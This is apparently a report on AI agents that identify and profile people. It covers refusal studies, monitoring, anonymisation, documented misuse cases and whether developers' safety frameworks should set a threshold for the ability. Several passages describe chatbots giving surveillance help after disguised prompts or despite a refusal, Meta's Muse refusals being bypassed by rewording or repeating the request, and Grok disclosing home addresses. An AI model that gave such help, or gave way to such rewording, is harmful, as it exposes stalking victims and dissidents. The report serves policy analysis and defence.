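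Such a test measures whether a model follows its developer's rules on requests like those in the test, not how much the model could find if it agreed to help. To show how much of the protection depends on refusals, a developer would have to report both measurements for the same model and the same targets. Training models to refuse to identify faces raises the same issue, since a model that won't name a stranger in a photograph may still be able to find the name from other clues.

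### ChatGPT and surveillance requests

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) tested what an ordinary chatbot user might receive. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent ChatGPT 110 requests for help with surveillance, using the public website without logging in. Half the requests were worded plainly, and half used techniques from earlier research for getting around safeguards. They read every answer themselves.

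ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%). The researchers repeated the other 22 after adding a short opening text that earlier research had used to weaken refusals, and ChatGPT answered eight of them. It gave substantial help with 40 of the 55 disguised requests (73%). The plain and disguised requests were for different things, so the gap between 60% and 73% does not measure how well the disguises worked.

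Only 17 of the 110 requests were in the category closest to identification and tracking, which covers profiling, locating and unmasking individuals. ChatGPT helped with 12 of them. The other 93 included requests about camera networks, disinformation and programs that monitor messages. Some described work that a legitimate engineer might do, and ChatGPT answered an especially high share of the requests for help planning surveillance equipment (12 of 15).

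The 60% is not ChatGPT's general acceptance rate for surveillance requests, because Hussain and Vincent did not use a representative sample. They adjusted their requests after a pilot and wanted to show the range of possible answers. They asked each question once in its original form, and the website did not show which version of the model had answered. They studied explanations and code but did not test whether ChatGPT could find a real person. An agent that carries out the search could help a stalker who could not follow written directions.

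The study provides more evidence that a model can refuse a request and still help with it. Three answers to disguised requests contained a refusal but also included code for a narrower version of the harmful program. In another case, ChatGPT said it could not help identify or suppress dissidents, then described how surveillance systems would do it.

Automatic graders disagreed about answers that refused but then gave real help. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels for 84.5% of the answers when its instructions didn't cover such cases, and for 92.7% with an instruction to count them as help. Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement rose from 93.6% to 95.5% with the same change. A reported refusal rate can therefore depend on whether the grader's instructions cover these cases.

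### Who loses when an agent refuses

Stricter refusals also affect people with good reasons to search. A journalist may need to check whether an anonymous source works at the company she accuses. A fraud investigator may need to link twenty online shops to one seller. A woman who receives threats from an unknown account may want to know whether her former partner runs it, and a police investigation may take months or never start.

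People who want to check their own exposure have an especially strong claim to an agent's help. Someone planning to leave a violent partner could use a dossier about herself to decide which pages to remove first.

But a stalker can also claim to be a journalist, or enter the victim's name and ask what strangers could learn about "me". A provider could ask users to prove their identity before an agent investigates them, and newsrooms or investigators could apply for special access. However, these checks would create another store of identity documents and exclude freelance journalists and victims who cannot show credentials.

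Paleka and colleagues asked the volunteers who had read their own dossiers whether AI assistants should help profile people. According to 爱范儿, 42% said assistants should usually refuse, 14% said they should usually help, and 44% chose neither answer. These volunteers had agreed to be investigated and had seen the results, so their views may differ from the public's. Someone who wants assistants to refuse most requests may still want them to help people compile files about themselves.

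As a compromise, an agent could refuse only part of a task. It could confirm that a source works where she says she does but withhold her address, or show a user which websites reveal an address without repeating it. This would preserve many legitimate uses while withholding some of the information a stalker needs. It would not help an investigator who needs the address to deliver court papers.

### Monitoring by AI companies

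An agent decides whether to refuse each request individually, but someone can spread the work of profiling a person over many requests that look harmless. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also review an account's activity over time and suspend the account.

Hussain and Vincent describe a case from February 2025 in which OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China. The users had asked ChatGPT to debug a program for monitoring social media, which is an ordinary programming request. Their other requests made the purpose much clearer, and included promotional material about passing the results on protests to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. The case shows that a provider can find this kind of use, but not how many similar accounts OpenAI missed or how much work the users had finished before the ban.

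Monitoring for rare misuse also produces many false alarms. Suppose a million people ask an agent to research someone, and one in a thousand of them is a stalker. A monitor that flags 90% of the stalkers and 1% of everyone else would flag 900 stalkers and 9,990 other people. Only about 8% of the flags would be correct. Staff who checked the flags would have to read thousands of innocent conversations, including some about journalists' confidential sources.

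Users can also avoid the provider altogether by running an open model. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested whether AI agents could run romance scams, a related form of misuse, in an artificial online environment. The most advanced models' safeguards held, and very small models were not capable enough. But medium-sized open models could run the scams and cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human workers.

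People who want to identify someone can also switch to open-weight models. In Wen and Li's test, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash named about as many people as the best closed models did. Monitoring therefore stops people who use a company's service and don't know how to switch, which may include many jealous former partners but probably not governments.

Outsiders often know little about which protections an agent has. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on an index of AI agents and warns that, without safety disclosures, people may discover weaknesses only after someone exploits them. A provider could publish how many accounts it suspends for profiling people and how many of those suspensions it reverses on appeal, without explaining how its monitor works.

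### Limits on access to websites

Websites can make user data harder to collect by restricting access to it and detecting automated scraping. The Decoder mentions both as possible countermeasures to deanonymization, but warns that effective ones are hard to find.

Limits on bulk access work best against attacks that need many people's posts. To search among the 89,000 Hacker News accounts in Lermen and colleagues' largest test, an attacker needs the posts from every account. A website could slow the attacker down by restricting how many profiles a visitor can open in an hour. But a stalker with one target needs only that person's posts and perhaps a few dozen other pages, which is within normal use. The limits also don't protect posts that somebody has already copied.

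Some websites try to keep AI agents out. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) measured how the most popular websites, and a sample of less popular ones, respond to visitors that identify themselves as AI agents. About one site in five refused them. Most of the refusals disappeared when the agent claimed to be an ordinary browser, and most were not stated in any published policy. On most of the affected pages, the site's response changed what the agents told their users.

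This kind of block mainly stops agents that identify themselves honestly, so it gives developers a reason to hide what their agents are unless the law or a contract requires them to disclose it. According to the University of Cambridge, Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet, an AI browser agent, did not identify itself when it used Amazon's services. If websites could reliably verify agents, they could apply different rules to a shopping assistant and a profiling service, at least when the agents' developers cooperate.

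Even so, removing pages from search engines could reduce identification considerably. Wen and Li's agents had more trouble finding the right page than recognising the person on it, so removing a page could help more than rewording it. The benefit is smaller when other websites repeat the same facts. Paleka and colleagues' agent also used commercial databases, which a social network cannot control.

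Websites could also display less of people's history. 爱范儿 argues that platforms should reconsider what user data they keep and make public. This might help because, in Lermen and colleagues' film experiment, people were much harder to match when their two sets of posts had few films in common. If a forum hid posts after a year unless the people who wrote them chose otherwise, an agent would have fewer details to compare, but readers would lose old technical advice and evidence of what public figures once wrote.

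### Removing identifying details from text

Publishers of interviews, court rulings or chat logs can remove identifying details first. Software is good at finding names, email addresses and telephone numbers, but the remaining facts can still identify someone. GPT-5.4-mini used such facts to identify the speaker in most of the masked interviews that Li, Wen and Li gave it.

Masking works better when a text contains few other details. Ko and colleagues gave their agent 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, and for most of them it narrowed the user's identity only to a broad group of people.

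Stronger anonymisation has to make such facts less precise. Suppose the nurse's town has 200 children's nurses and one in 100 of them owns a greyhound, so two people fit both details. If the publisher changes "greyhound" to "dog", and one nurse in four has a dog, 50 people fit. If it also changes "children's nurse" to "hospital worker", and a quarter of the town's 3,000 hospital workers have a dog, 750 fit. But the text may then be useless to a researcher who wants to study the strain of nursing sick children.

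A publisher can look for a better balance between privacy and useful detail by testing the text before release. It can have an agent try to identify each person, check which details led to a correct name, make only those details less precise, and then repeat the test on the edited text. This is more informative than counting deleted names because it shows whether the agent can still identify someone by combining the remaining facts. The publisher should use an agent at least as capable as those available to attackers and give it several attempts.

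Passing the test does not guarantee lasting protection. A later model may be able to identify someone from the same facts, or someone may publish a staff list that supplies the missing detail. The publisher cannot recall copies that readers have already downloaded. For very sensitive interviews, it may be safer to give researchers access on a controlled computer than to publish the text.

People have less control over their own posts, because other people's replies and copies may remain after they edit or delete a post. They can still use separate accounts for unrelated parts of their lives, which reduces the number of details an agent can combine.

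### Planting false information

People can also add false facts to try to mislead an agent. Paleka and colleagues tried this with only one volunteer, using false facts that had to be inconspicuous and easy to reverse. An invented girlfriend barely slowed their agent, and the others had no effect. 爱范儿 reports that the agent compared the false facts with other sources and wrote in its dossier that the volunteer was deliberately obscuring some information.

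In this case the decoys revealed that the volunteer had something to protect. They also competed with older, consistent information that the volunteer could not change. A single trial cannot show how well decoys would work for someone with a smaller online presence or against an agent with a tighter budget.

False clues have worked better when an agent has little else to examine. They worked well in Shi and colleagues' photograph test, where the model had only one picture of each place. Someone who posts a single altered photograph may therefore be better protected than someone who adds one false fact to twenty years of records.

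Posting false personal details as decoys can harm other people. If someone being stalked puts a false address online, the stalker may go there and frighten the residents. An invented employer or birth year is less risky for strangers, but it may cause trouble when a bank or a real employer checks the person's history.

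## Is there evidence of real misuse?

People have used language models to investigate private individuals, but few cases are well documented. In the best-known criminal cases of 2025 and 2026, AI was reportedly used for something other than finding the victim. The misuse most similar to the published tests involves automated doxxing tools that a monitoring group found on a far-right forum.

### Criminal cases

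In December 2025 a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted a man on 14 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats (U.S. Department of Justice, *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats*, 2025). He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking*, 2026). According to CBS News, he harassed 11 women from five states in person, on social media and through his podcast (*Self-proclaimed Pittsburgh influencer pleads guilty to stalking 11 women*).

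Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* reports that prosecutors alleged the man used ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend", and that it encouraged him to continue his podcast and to visit more gyms to find women. That advice could have led him to new victims, but it is different from finding a particular woman's address. The evidence for the encouragement also seems to come at least partly from the defendant, who has an obvious reason to share the blame. Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* reports that he claimed ChatGPT had encouraged him.

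A Florida case from 2026 began when OpenAI reported a user to the FBI. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today report, says the man started confiding in ChatGPT after a break-up. He described his former girlfriend's hobbies and the places she often went, and soon began writing threats to rape and kill her in his messages to ChatGPT. He also harassed her directly by phone, text and social media. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

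In this case the user gave the chatbot information about the victim's routine, which he knew from their relationship. The police file doesn't show how ChatGPT replied, because the logs that federal agents passed to the sheriff's office contained only his side of the conversation. Those logs can show that he described a plan, but not that the chatbot helped him make it, so they can't confirm the statement in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) that he used ChatGPT to orchestrate the crime.

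In a third case, which has not led to a conviction, AI allegedly had a more practical role, producing material for the harassment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge After Posting AI-Generated Nude Images* (2026) describes a June 2026 indictment. Prosecutors allege that the defendant spread fake material about the victim and used spoofed accounts to direct members of an online forum to it.

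### Chatbots that gave out names and addresses

A chatbot can also expose someone by answering a stranger's question. CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* reports that in early 2026 Grok, xAI's chatbot, revealed the legal name and address of a performer who worked under a stage name. The performer said the name became public only through Grok and that other AI programs then spread the private information across the internet.

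The performer's statement is good evidence that the disclosure happened and did harm, but an outsider cannot easily tell how Grok got the name. It may have repeated a web page that few people had seen, or connected the stage name to the legal name by combining clues. Only combining clues would be the kind of deanonymization that researchers have tested, though the result for the performer is the same.

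Grok has also given out the addresses of people who are not famous. *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, discusses a test by the news site Futurism in which Grok provided the correct current home address for at least 10 of 33 private people. EPIC thinks the information came from data brokers. If so, a stalker could already buy it for a few dollars, but Grok makes stalking easier because the stalker no longer has to find a broker or leave a record of a payment.

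EPIC's writer asked four other chatbots whether they could provide someone's home address. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI all refused, at least at first. The writer named nobody and gave no reason for asking, so the request was easier to refuse than one that named a particular person and included a plausible excuse.

### Meta's Muse agent

On 8 September 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched a personal agent called Muse. Journalists at Hunterbrook then spent two days testing whether it would identify people in vulnerable groups. Antipov reports that they asked it to find people including undocumented immigrants, transgender teachers, Iranian dissidents, election workers and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Muse returned 10 to 100 accounts per request, and sometimes used a web search to add a full name or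 an employer.

The journalists also tried Muse on individual accounts. It named one person whose identity news reports had withheld because of a risk of persecution, and it linked several pseudonymous accounts to a single owner. Muse sometimes refused a request because of the danger of profiling or harassment, but slightly rewording the request got around the refusal. In several tests, repeating the request was enough.

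Journalists ran this test, so it shows what an ordinary customer could have done in September 2026 but is not evidence that any customer did it. The test also has no count of how many of the listed people really belonged to the group, so it can't be compared with the precision and recall figures from research.

Unlike the agents in most published tests, Muse can search posts on Meta's own platforms. Antipov notes that other companies' assistants lack comparable access because Meta offers no general interface for searching posts. A test of an agent that uses only the open web could therefore underestimate what a platform's own agent can find.

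*Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (Vikram, 2026) reports that Montana's attorney general announced an investigation into Muse on 23 November. Some customers could reportedly see strangers' bank balances, and the agent reportedly profiles its users. Montana has also demanded documents about any profile that Muse creates "for every person in the user's life", which would include people who have never used it. The investigation has produced no findings yet, and leaked bank balances would be a security failure, not a case of identifying someone from public clues.

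### Doxxing tools on a far-right forum

In August 2026 the research group Open Measures reported that users of a far-right imageboard, an anonymous forum whose members coordinate harassment, had built AI tools for doxxing. According to Antipov's summary of the report, Open Measures found discussions of at least three such tools, the first from October 2025. The developers had connected existing language models to search services and databases of leaked personal information, so that a user could enter a name and receive a report.

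Forum members tried the first tool on real targets, and its developer added features they suggested. In March 2026 another member released what he called a fully autonomous doxxing agent and claimed it could produce a complete dossier from one request. Open Measures found finished reports on at least four private individuals, as well as mentions of the tools on a second forum and in a chat channel. It withheld the tools' names and web addresses to avoid advertising them.

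This is the strongest evidence that people have used language models to compile dossiers to hurt someone. The finished reports are stronger evidence than an advertisement for a tool, and Open Measures is a named source that other researchers can question. But the claim that the March tool works almost without human help comes from its developer. The four reports do not establish how accurate the tools are, or whether anyone later threatened the people described.

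The leaked databases may also account for much of what the tools can do. If a stolen customer list contains someone's name and address, an ordinary search program can find the address without a language model. A language model is more useful for working out which of several people with the same name is the target, but forum members warned each other that the models mixed people up or invented details. Such a mistake could start a harassment campaign against the wrong person.

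Commercial tools have been around for longer. *New AI Tool creates dossiers of users based on YouTube comments* (Brinkmann, 2025) describes one that the news site 404 Media had reported on. A product's existence shows that somebody expects demand for it, but is much weaker evidence of harm than a finished file on a real target.

### States and their contractors

The Chinese monitoring software that led OpenAI to ban accounts in February 2025 is one of the better-documented examples of state-linked use. It collected anti-Chinese posts in real time and, according to Nover in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*, ran on Llama, Meta's open model. Finding a post is a step towards identifying its author, but this case does not establish that a language model identified anonymous critics.

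The same gap appears in reports about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations. Raw Story's *ICE builds round-the-clock hunt to unmask online accounts* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that ICE pays contractors millions of dollars to search social media for posts it considers a threat. ICE says the programme looks for threats to its agents, while critics see an attack on free speech, according to Hindustan Times' *How ICE Is Weaponizing Social Media Against Its Critics* (2026). Flagging a post is a separate task from identifying its author, which a government can do without AI.

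According to Raw Story's *'Shocked and scared'* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union alleges in a November 2026 lawsuit that federal prosecutors secretly demanded that technology companies identify anonymous users who had criticised ICE. A company may hold an account's email address, telephone number and connection records, which are usually better evidence of the user's identity than an agent's guess. Agents are therefore likely to matter more to a state that wants to identify critics on foreign platforms, because those platforms can ignore its demands.

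*ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents* (Loftus, 2026) reports that ICE told its staff in a memo that new AI technology would protect them from being identified. Some employees worry that the agency could use it to find whistleblowers. Their concern is reasonable, because software that looks for leaked information about staff could also help to find out who leaked it, but it is not evidence that ICE has used the technology this way.

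### Why the record is thin

A victim usually sees only the result of a search. If a former partner appears outside the invented nurse's new home, she cannot tell whether he asked an agent, bought the address from a broker or heard it from a mutual friend, so she cannot report the method to a support organisation or the police. Police statistics that classify the offence as stalking will not show the method either, unless officers discover it and have somewhere to record it.

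Prosecutors may have little reason to find out how a stalker got the victim's address. To prove stalking, they mainly need to show what he did to the victim, and his messages and visits are often enough to show that. The Pittsburgh and Florida cases became known as AI cases because one man talked about his chatbot and the other threatened murder where a company that reviews such threats could see it. Someone who asks an agent for an address and says nothing more about it would attract much less attention.

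AI incident databases depend on what others have already published, and counts based on their labels can be misleading. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1506* (2026) covers the Pittsburgh case. Its editors created the entry on 30 May 2026, about six months after the indictment, and it contains two reports. Software automatically classified the case as "overreliance and unsafe use", with the AI as the main cause and the harm as unintentional. A researcher who counted only incidents labelled as malicious use or privacy violations would therefore miss it. Searching the descriptions for "doxxing" would find the case, but the researcher might then wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had located the victims.

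AI companies could see much more than the police or the press, but their misuse reports describe selected cases. OpenAI's report from early 2026 focused mainly on scams and influence operations, according to CyberScoop, and described four covert influence operations and three romance scams. Organised groups run these operations through many accounts, which probably makes them easier to detect and more useful to write about than a man trying to locate a woman. Such a report cannot show how many users tried to locate a private person. Even the most complete report would leave out people who run open models on their own computers.

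### What an absence of cases can show

There could be a fairly large number of real cases even if few are known, because several things must happen before a case becomes public. Suppose 1,000 stalkers in a country use an agent to find someone in one year. If one in ten faces charges, investigators read the agent's logs in one in ten of those cases, and a public document mentions the search in one in ten of those, we would expect one public case. There would be about a 37% chance of seeing none.

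With 100,000 such stalkers, the same assumptions would produce about 100 public cases a year, and reporters would be unlikely to miss them all. The percentages are invented, but the comparison shows why the lack of court cases is only limited evidence. It is some evidence against stalkers already using agents routinely to find victims, and very little evidence against hundreds of people doing so.

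Court cases also lag behind the technology. The Pittsburgh man's offences began in May 2025, and he pleaded guilty ten months later. Muse launched in September 2026, so a stalker who used it in its first week might not appear in court until well into 2027.

Even if misuse is rare, that would not prove that refusals and monitoring work. Stalkers who already know a victim's address, or can buy it from a data broker, may not need an agent yet. That could change if more victims keep their addresses out of brokers' files.

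## Should this ability have a dangerous-capability threshold?

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no threshold for identifying or profiling people. The ability probably wouldn't meet OpenAI's criteria for one, mainly because the likely harm is far smaller in scale than the harms those criteria cover. An agent has already passed the most obvious level for such a threshold, so the threshold's value would depend on what developers promised to do in response.

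### How a threshold works

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies, defines a capability threshold as the point "at which specific AI capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". A working threshold needs a named ability, a test for it, a level that counts as dangerous, and a response the developer has promised in advance.

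Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides an example of such a threshold. One ability named in version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, is helping people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it helps them significantly and the weapons could do catastrophic damage. In response, Anthropic maintains filters that block dangerous answers, exempts trusted users from them, pays outsiders to look for ways around them, and protects the model against theft. The test is the vaguest part, because Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

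The promise can also be weaker than it sounds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

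Developers also judge for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Frameworks and laws in late 2026

Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. The policy that sets them covers only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic describes as harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social impacts. A user who compiles a dossier may therefore break Anthropic's rules, but a model's skill at compiling dossiers does not trigger any safeguards under the catastrophic-risk policy.

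The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It also has research categories for abilities that could do severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists these categories, which include long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance and nuclear risks, but not identification or profiling. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

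Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on Critical Capability Levels in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Profiling is not one of these areas, but the manipulation level might apply if a model used personal files to manipulate people far more effectively. Chen and colleagues' volunteers preferred messages based on their profiles, but choosing an attractive job offer is much less serious than the large-scale harm this level is meant to catch.

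The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, leaves more room for a profiling threshold. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and personal data, so mass profiling could qualify. Developers decide whether a risk is systemic by considering how fast the harm spreads, how hard it is to reverse and whether a few people could cause a lot of it. A developer who decided that profiling was a systemic risk would have to set and apply criteria for an acceptable level of that risk, but the code does not require developers to reach that conclusion.

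California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover a thousand stalkers who each used an agent to find one victim, because each case would be a separate incident.

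New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. It also does not name profiling. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for both state laws and the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why they focus on similar dangers.

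| Document | Threshold for identifying or profiling | Wider clause that might apply | Where the subject is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | No | None that fits well | Usage policy |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | No | A new tracked category, if the ability met all five criteria | Usage policies and Model Spec |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | No | Harmful manipulation, in extreme cases | Google's rules for users |
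| EU code of practice | No | Systemic risks to fundamental rights | The developer's own assessment, and EU privacy law |
| California's SB 53 | No | None, unless one incident meets the definition of a catastrophe | Other state laws |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | None, for the same reason | Other state laws |

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has published the most explicit test for which abilities should have a threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria, all of which an ability must meet: "plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

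For the threat to count as plausible, there must be a causal path from this ability to harm on that scale. A stalker who finds one woman falls short of it, but a government might not. It could use agents to name thousands of critics who post under pseudonyms on foreign platforms, then imprison or kill them, or threaten the relatives of those who have left the country. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions surveillance systems "built to identify and monitor dissidents". The path is therefore plausible, although no published case covers all of it.

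The ability only partly meets OpenAI's measurability criterion. It can clearly be measured on volunteers, but OpenAI also requires the test to closely track the potential for severe harm. Dissidents who expect a government to look for them probably reveal less than the volunteers did, so a high score on volunteers might be a poor measure of the danger to dissidents.

Severity is the main obstacle to setting a threshold. If fraudsters took an average of $1,000 from each victim they profiled, they would need 200 million victims to do $200 billion in damage. Deaths from stalking could add up over many years, but unrelated offenders would cause them. A repressive state seems to be the only single actor that could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries. But a state that can compel companies to hand over account records may not need an agent, so the agent's contribution could be much smaller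 than the total harm.

The ability meets the "novel" criterion better than it meets any of the others. OpenAI calls this criterion "net new", meaning that nobody could have produced the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, given the scale, the kind of attacker and the cost. One dossier is not new, since any private investigator could have written it. But suppose a city's police want files on 20,000 people who attended a protest. At the $284 per person that Paleka and colleagues' investigators charged, the files would cost about $5.7 million and take 80,000 hours, which is a year's work for 40 people. At the agent's $16 per person, they would cost $320,000, which a city might pay even if it could never have justified $5.7 million. Many copies of the agent could also work at once.

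The remaining criterion is that the severe harm is immediate or irreversible. The most serious cases meet it, since nobody can make a stalker forget a name and a dissident may spend years in prison. Some lesser harms can be partly undone, for example if a victim moves house or a website deletes a post.

Because the case for severity is weak, OpenAI can leave the ability untracked without breaking its own rules. It already does this with persuasion, which the first version of the framework tracked and which OpenAI now handles through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. But *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post written from inside OpenAI about its contract with the US Department of War, argues for tracking the use of AI to "collect, analyze, or de-anonymize people's data at mass scale" much as the company tracks cybersecurity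 and bioweapons. Mass-scale use is the version of the danger that comes closest to OpenAI's definition of severe.

### The case for a threshold

Supporters of a threshold can start with the falling cost of surveillance. *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) argues that the need for human labour has always limited spying. Developers might reply that AI makes almost everything cheaper, but their frameworks already take cost into account. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at "competitive costs", which it defines as within a factor of five. Models could therefore meet the threshold even if they cost several times as much as the researchers. By the same reasoning, the ability to replace investigators at an eighteenth of their cost could also be a warning sign.

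The analogy is limited because a lower price is dangerous only if the higher price was preventing harm. The cost argument is therefore stronger for identifying the people behind pseudonymous accounts than for finding Americans' home addresses, which data brokers already sold cheaply.

Exposure is permanent, which is a reason to act before a model's release. Courts can punish a stalker and order a website to remove a dossier, but they cannot restore someone's anonymity. With a threshold, a developer has to consider the danger while it can still add safeguards. An obvious objection is that one developer's caution protects nobody if attackers have another model that is just as good.

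The number of possible victims also matters. Existing thresholds are written for single disasters, and a definition like California's leaves out a harm that reaches thousands of people one at a time. Opponents can answer that such harms don't need a threshold, because a pandemic could kill millions before anyone had time to write a law, whereas stalking cases would accumulate slowly and lawmakers could respond to the first few hundred. But lawmakers can respond only if somebody notices those cases, and it may be that nobody is collecting the evidence.

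People may also stop speaking before anyone has identified them. The invented nurse could delete her posts about depression after reading that agents can unmask forum users, and other patients would lose her advice. *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance* argues that people who know they are being watched conform and censor themselves. This could be the largest harm, because it reaches people whom no agent ever investigates. It is also the hardest to use in a threshold, because the identification studies measure how many people an agent finds, not how many stop posting. A developer who publicised a frightening score might also discourage people from posting.

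The last argument in favour is that this ability is easier to test than some that developers already track. Volunteers can say whether a model's answers about them are right, whereas a developer cannot safely let a model help build a real biological weapon, and it is hard to tell whether a model would sabotage its owners. According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues think AI companies should make intrusive investigations of ordinary people a priority for misuse prevention and assess the risk before releasing a model, as they do for cyberattacks. They are calling for testing, which need not lead to a threshold. The remedy they mention in their paper's abstract is legal. They warn that "without legal limits" AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy.

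### The case against a threshold

Many opponents would first argue that profiling is less harmful than the few dangers that thresholds cover. Thresholds direct a developer's strongest safeguards and its senior staff's attention to those dangers, and adding lesser ones could weaken that focus. Google DeepMind (2025) says it sharpened its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the most rigorous treatment. Supporters can reply that a framework may have more than one grade of threshold. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a new kind, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. A lower grade for profiling could require testing and monitoring without implying that profiling is as dangerous as a pandemic.

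A second difficulty is that a model could cross the threshold just by becoming a better research assistant, because ordinary research uses the same skill. GIJN describes how journalists at BBC Eye, which makes investigative documentaries, built Haystack, a system of several agents, to study Russia's nationalist vigilante movement. The agents collected and analysed social media posts at a scale the team might not have had time for. Any improvement in finding sources, resolving contradictions or telling apart people with the same name would help a stalker as well as these journalists.

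Biology and computer security are dual-use too, and developers have not withheld every model that is good at them. Anthropic's exemptions for trusted users show how a company can block most people from dangerous answers while letting specialists continue their work. But filters work better when the content of a request reveals the danger. A question about making a pathogen more contagious is suspicious whoever asks it, whereas a recruiter and a woman's former husband could use the same words to ask where she works, and the question would be dangerous only from the former husband. The safeguards that a profiling threshold would trigger would therefore probably block more legitimate work, or miss more misuse, than those for biological weapons.

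Opponents can also point out that attackers have alternatives, including data brokers, face-search services and the open-weight models that matched the best closed ones in Wen and Li's test. Even cutting off a user may come too late. Schneier (2026) quotes a summary of surveillance cases reported by Anthropic, some involving automated dossiers, in which some of the systems kept running locally after users lost access to Claude (*On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report*).

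The misuse cases in the same report also suggest that a threshold aimed only at the newest and strongest model could miss the ones people actually misuse. Except in one case about copying a model's abilities, the users worked with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not Anthropic's strongest classes of model, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they do not show what typical offenders use.

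Supporters have two good replies to the argument from alternatives. First, some frameworks compare a new model with a fixed past baseline rather than with whatever is already available. OpenAI's criterion uses the tools of about 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each developer could excuse its next model by pointing to its competitors' last ones. Second, the strongest models remain well ahead at some tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, recognised far more of the anonymous conference reviewers than the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did. A safeguard on the leading model would still give temporary protection to the people whom only that model can identify.

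For an open-weight model, though, the developer would have to promise a much more drastic response. Monitoring and refusals can't be relied on once people run the model themselves, so the only reliable safeguard would be to keep the weights private. Applying that rule to every model that can research a person well would prevent the release of many useful open models, which is hard to justify for a harm that companies don't consider as serious as those from weapons.

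The most practical objection is that a threshold every leading model has already passed would change nothing, because companies would record that their models had crossed it and carry on. This is true if crossing the threshold requires only a one-time review, but it could instead create a continuing duty. Anthropic's plan for non-novel biological weapons, for example, is to "maintain or improve" protections it already has, so that threshold is still useful after a model crosses it. The EU code has developers who use risk tiers include at least one tier that the model has not reached. A profiling threshold would need a similar higher level so that later improvements could trigger a new response.

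### Measures short of a threshold

A developer could test every major model on volunteers and publish the results without promising to act on any particular score. Anthropic has done something similar by testing how well its models work out where photographs were taken. The test sketched earlier would cost about $15,000, which is little for a large AI company. Regular results would show whether the danger was growing, and lawmakers, platforms and victims' organisations could use them. But a company could publish a worrying result and still release the model unchanged.

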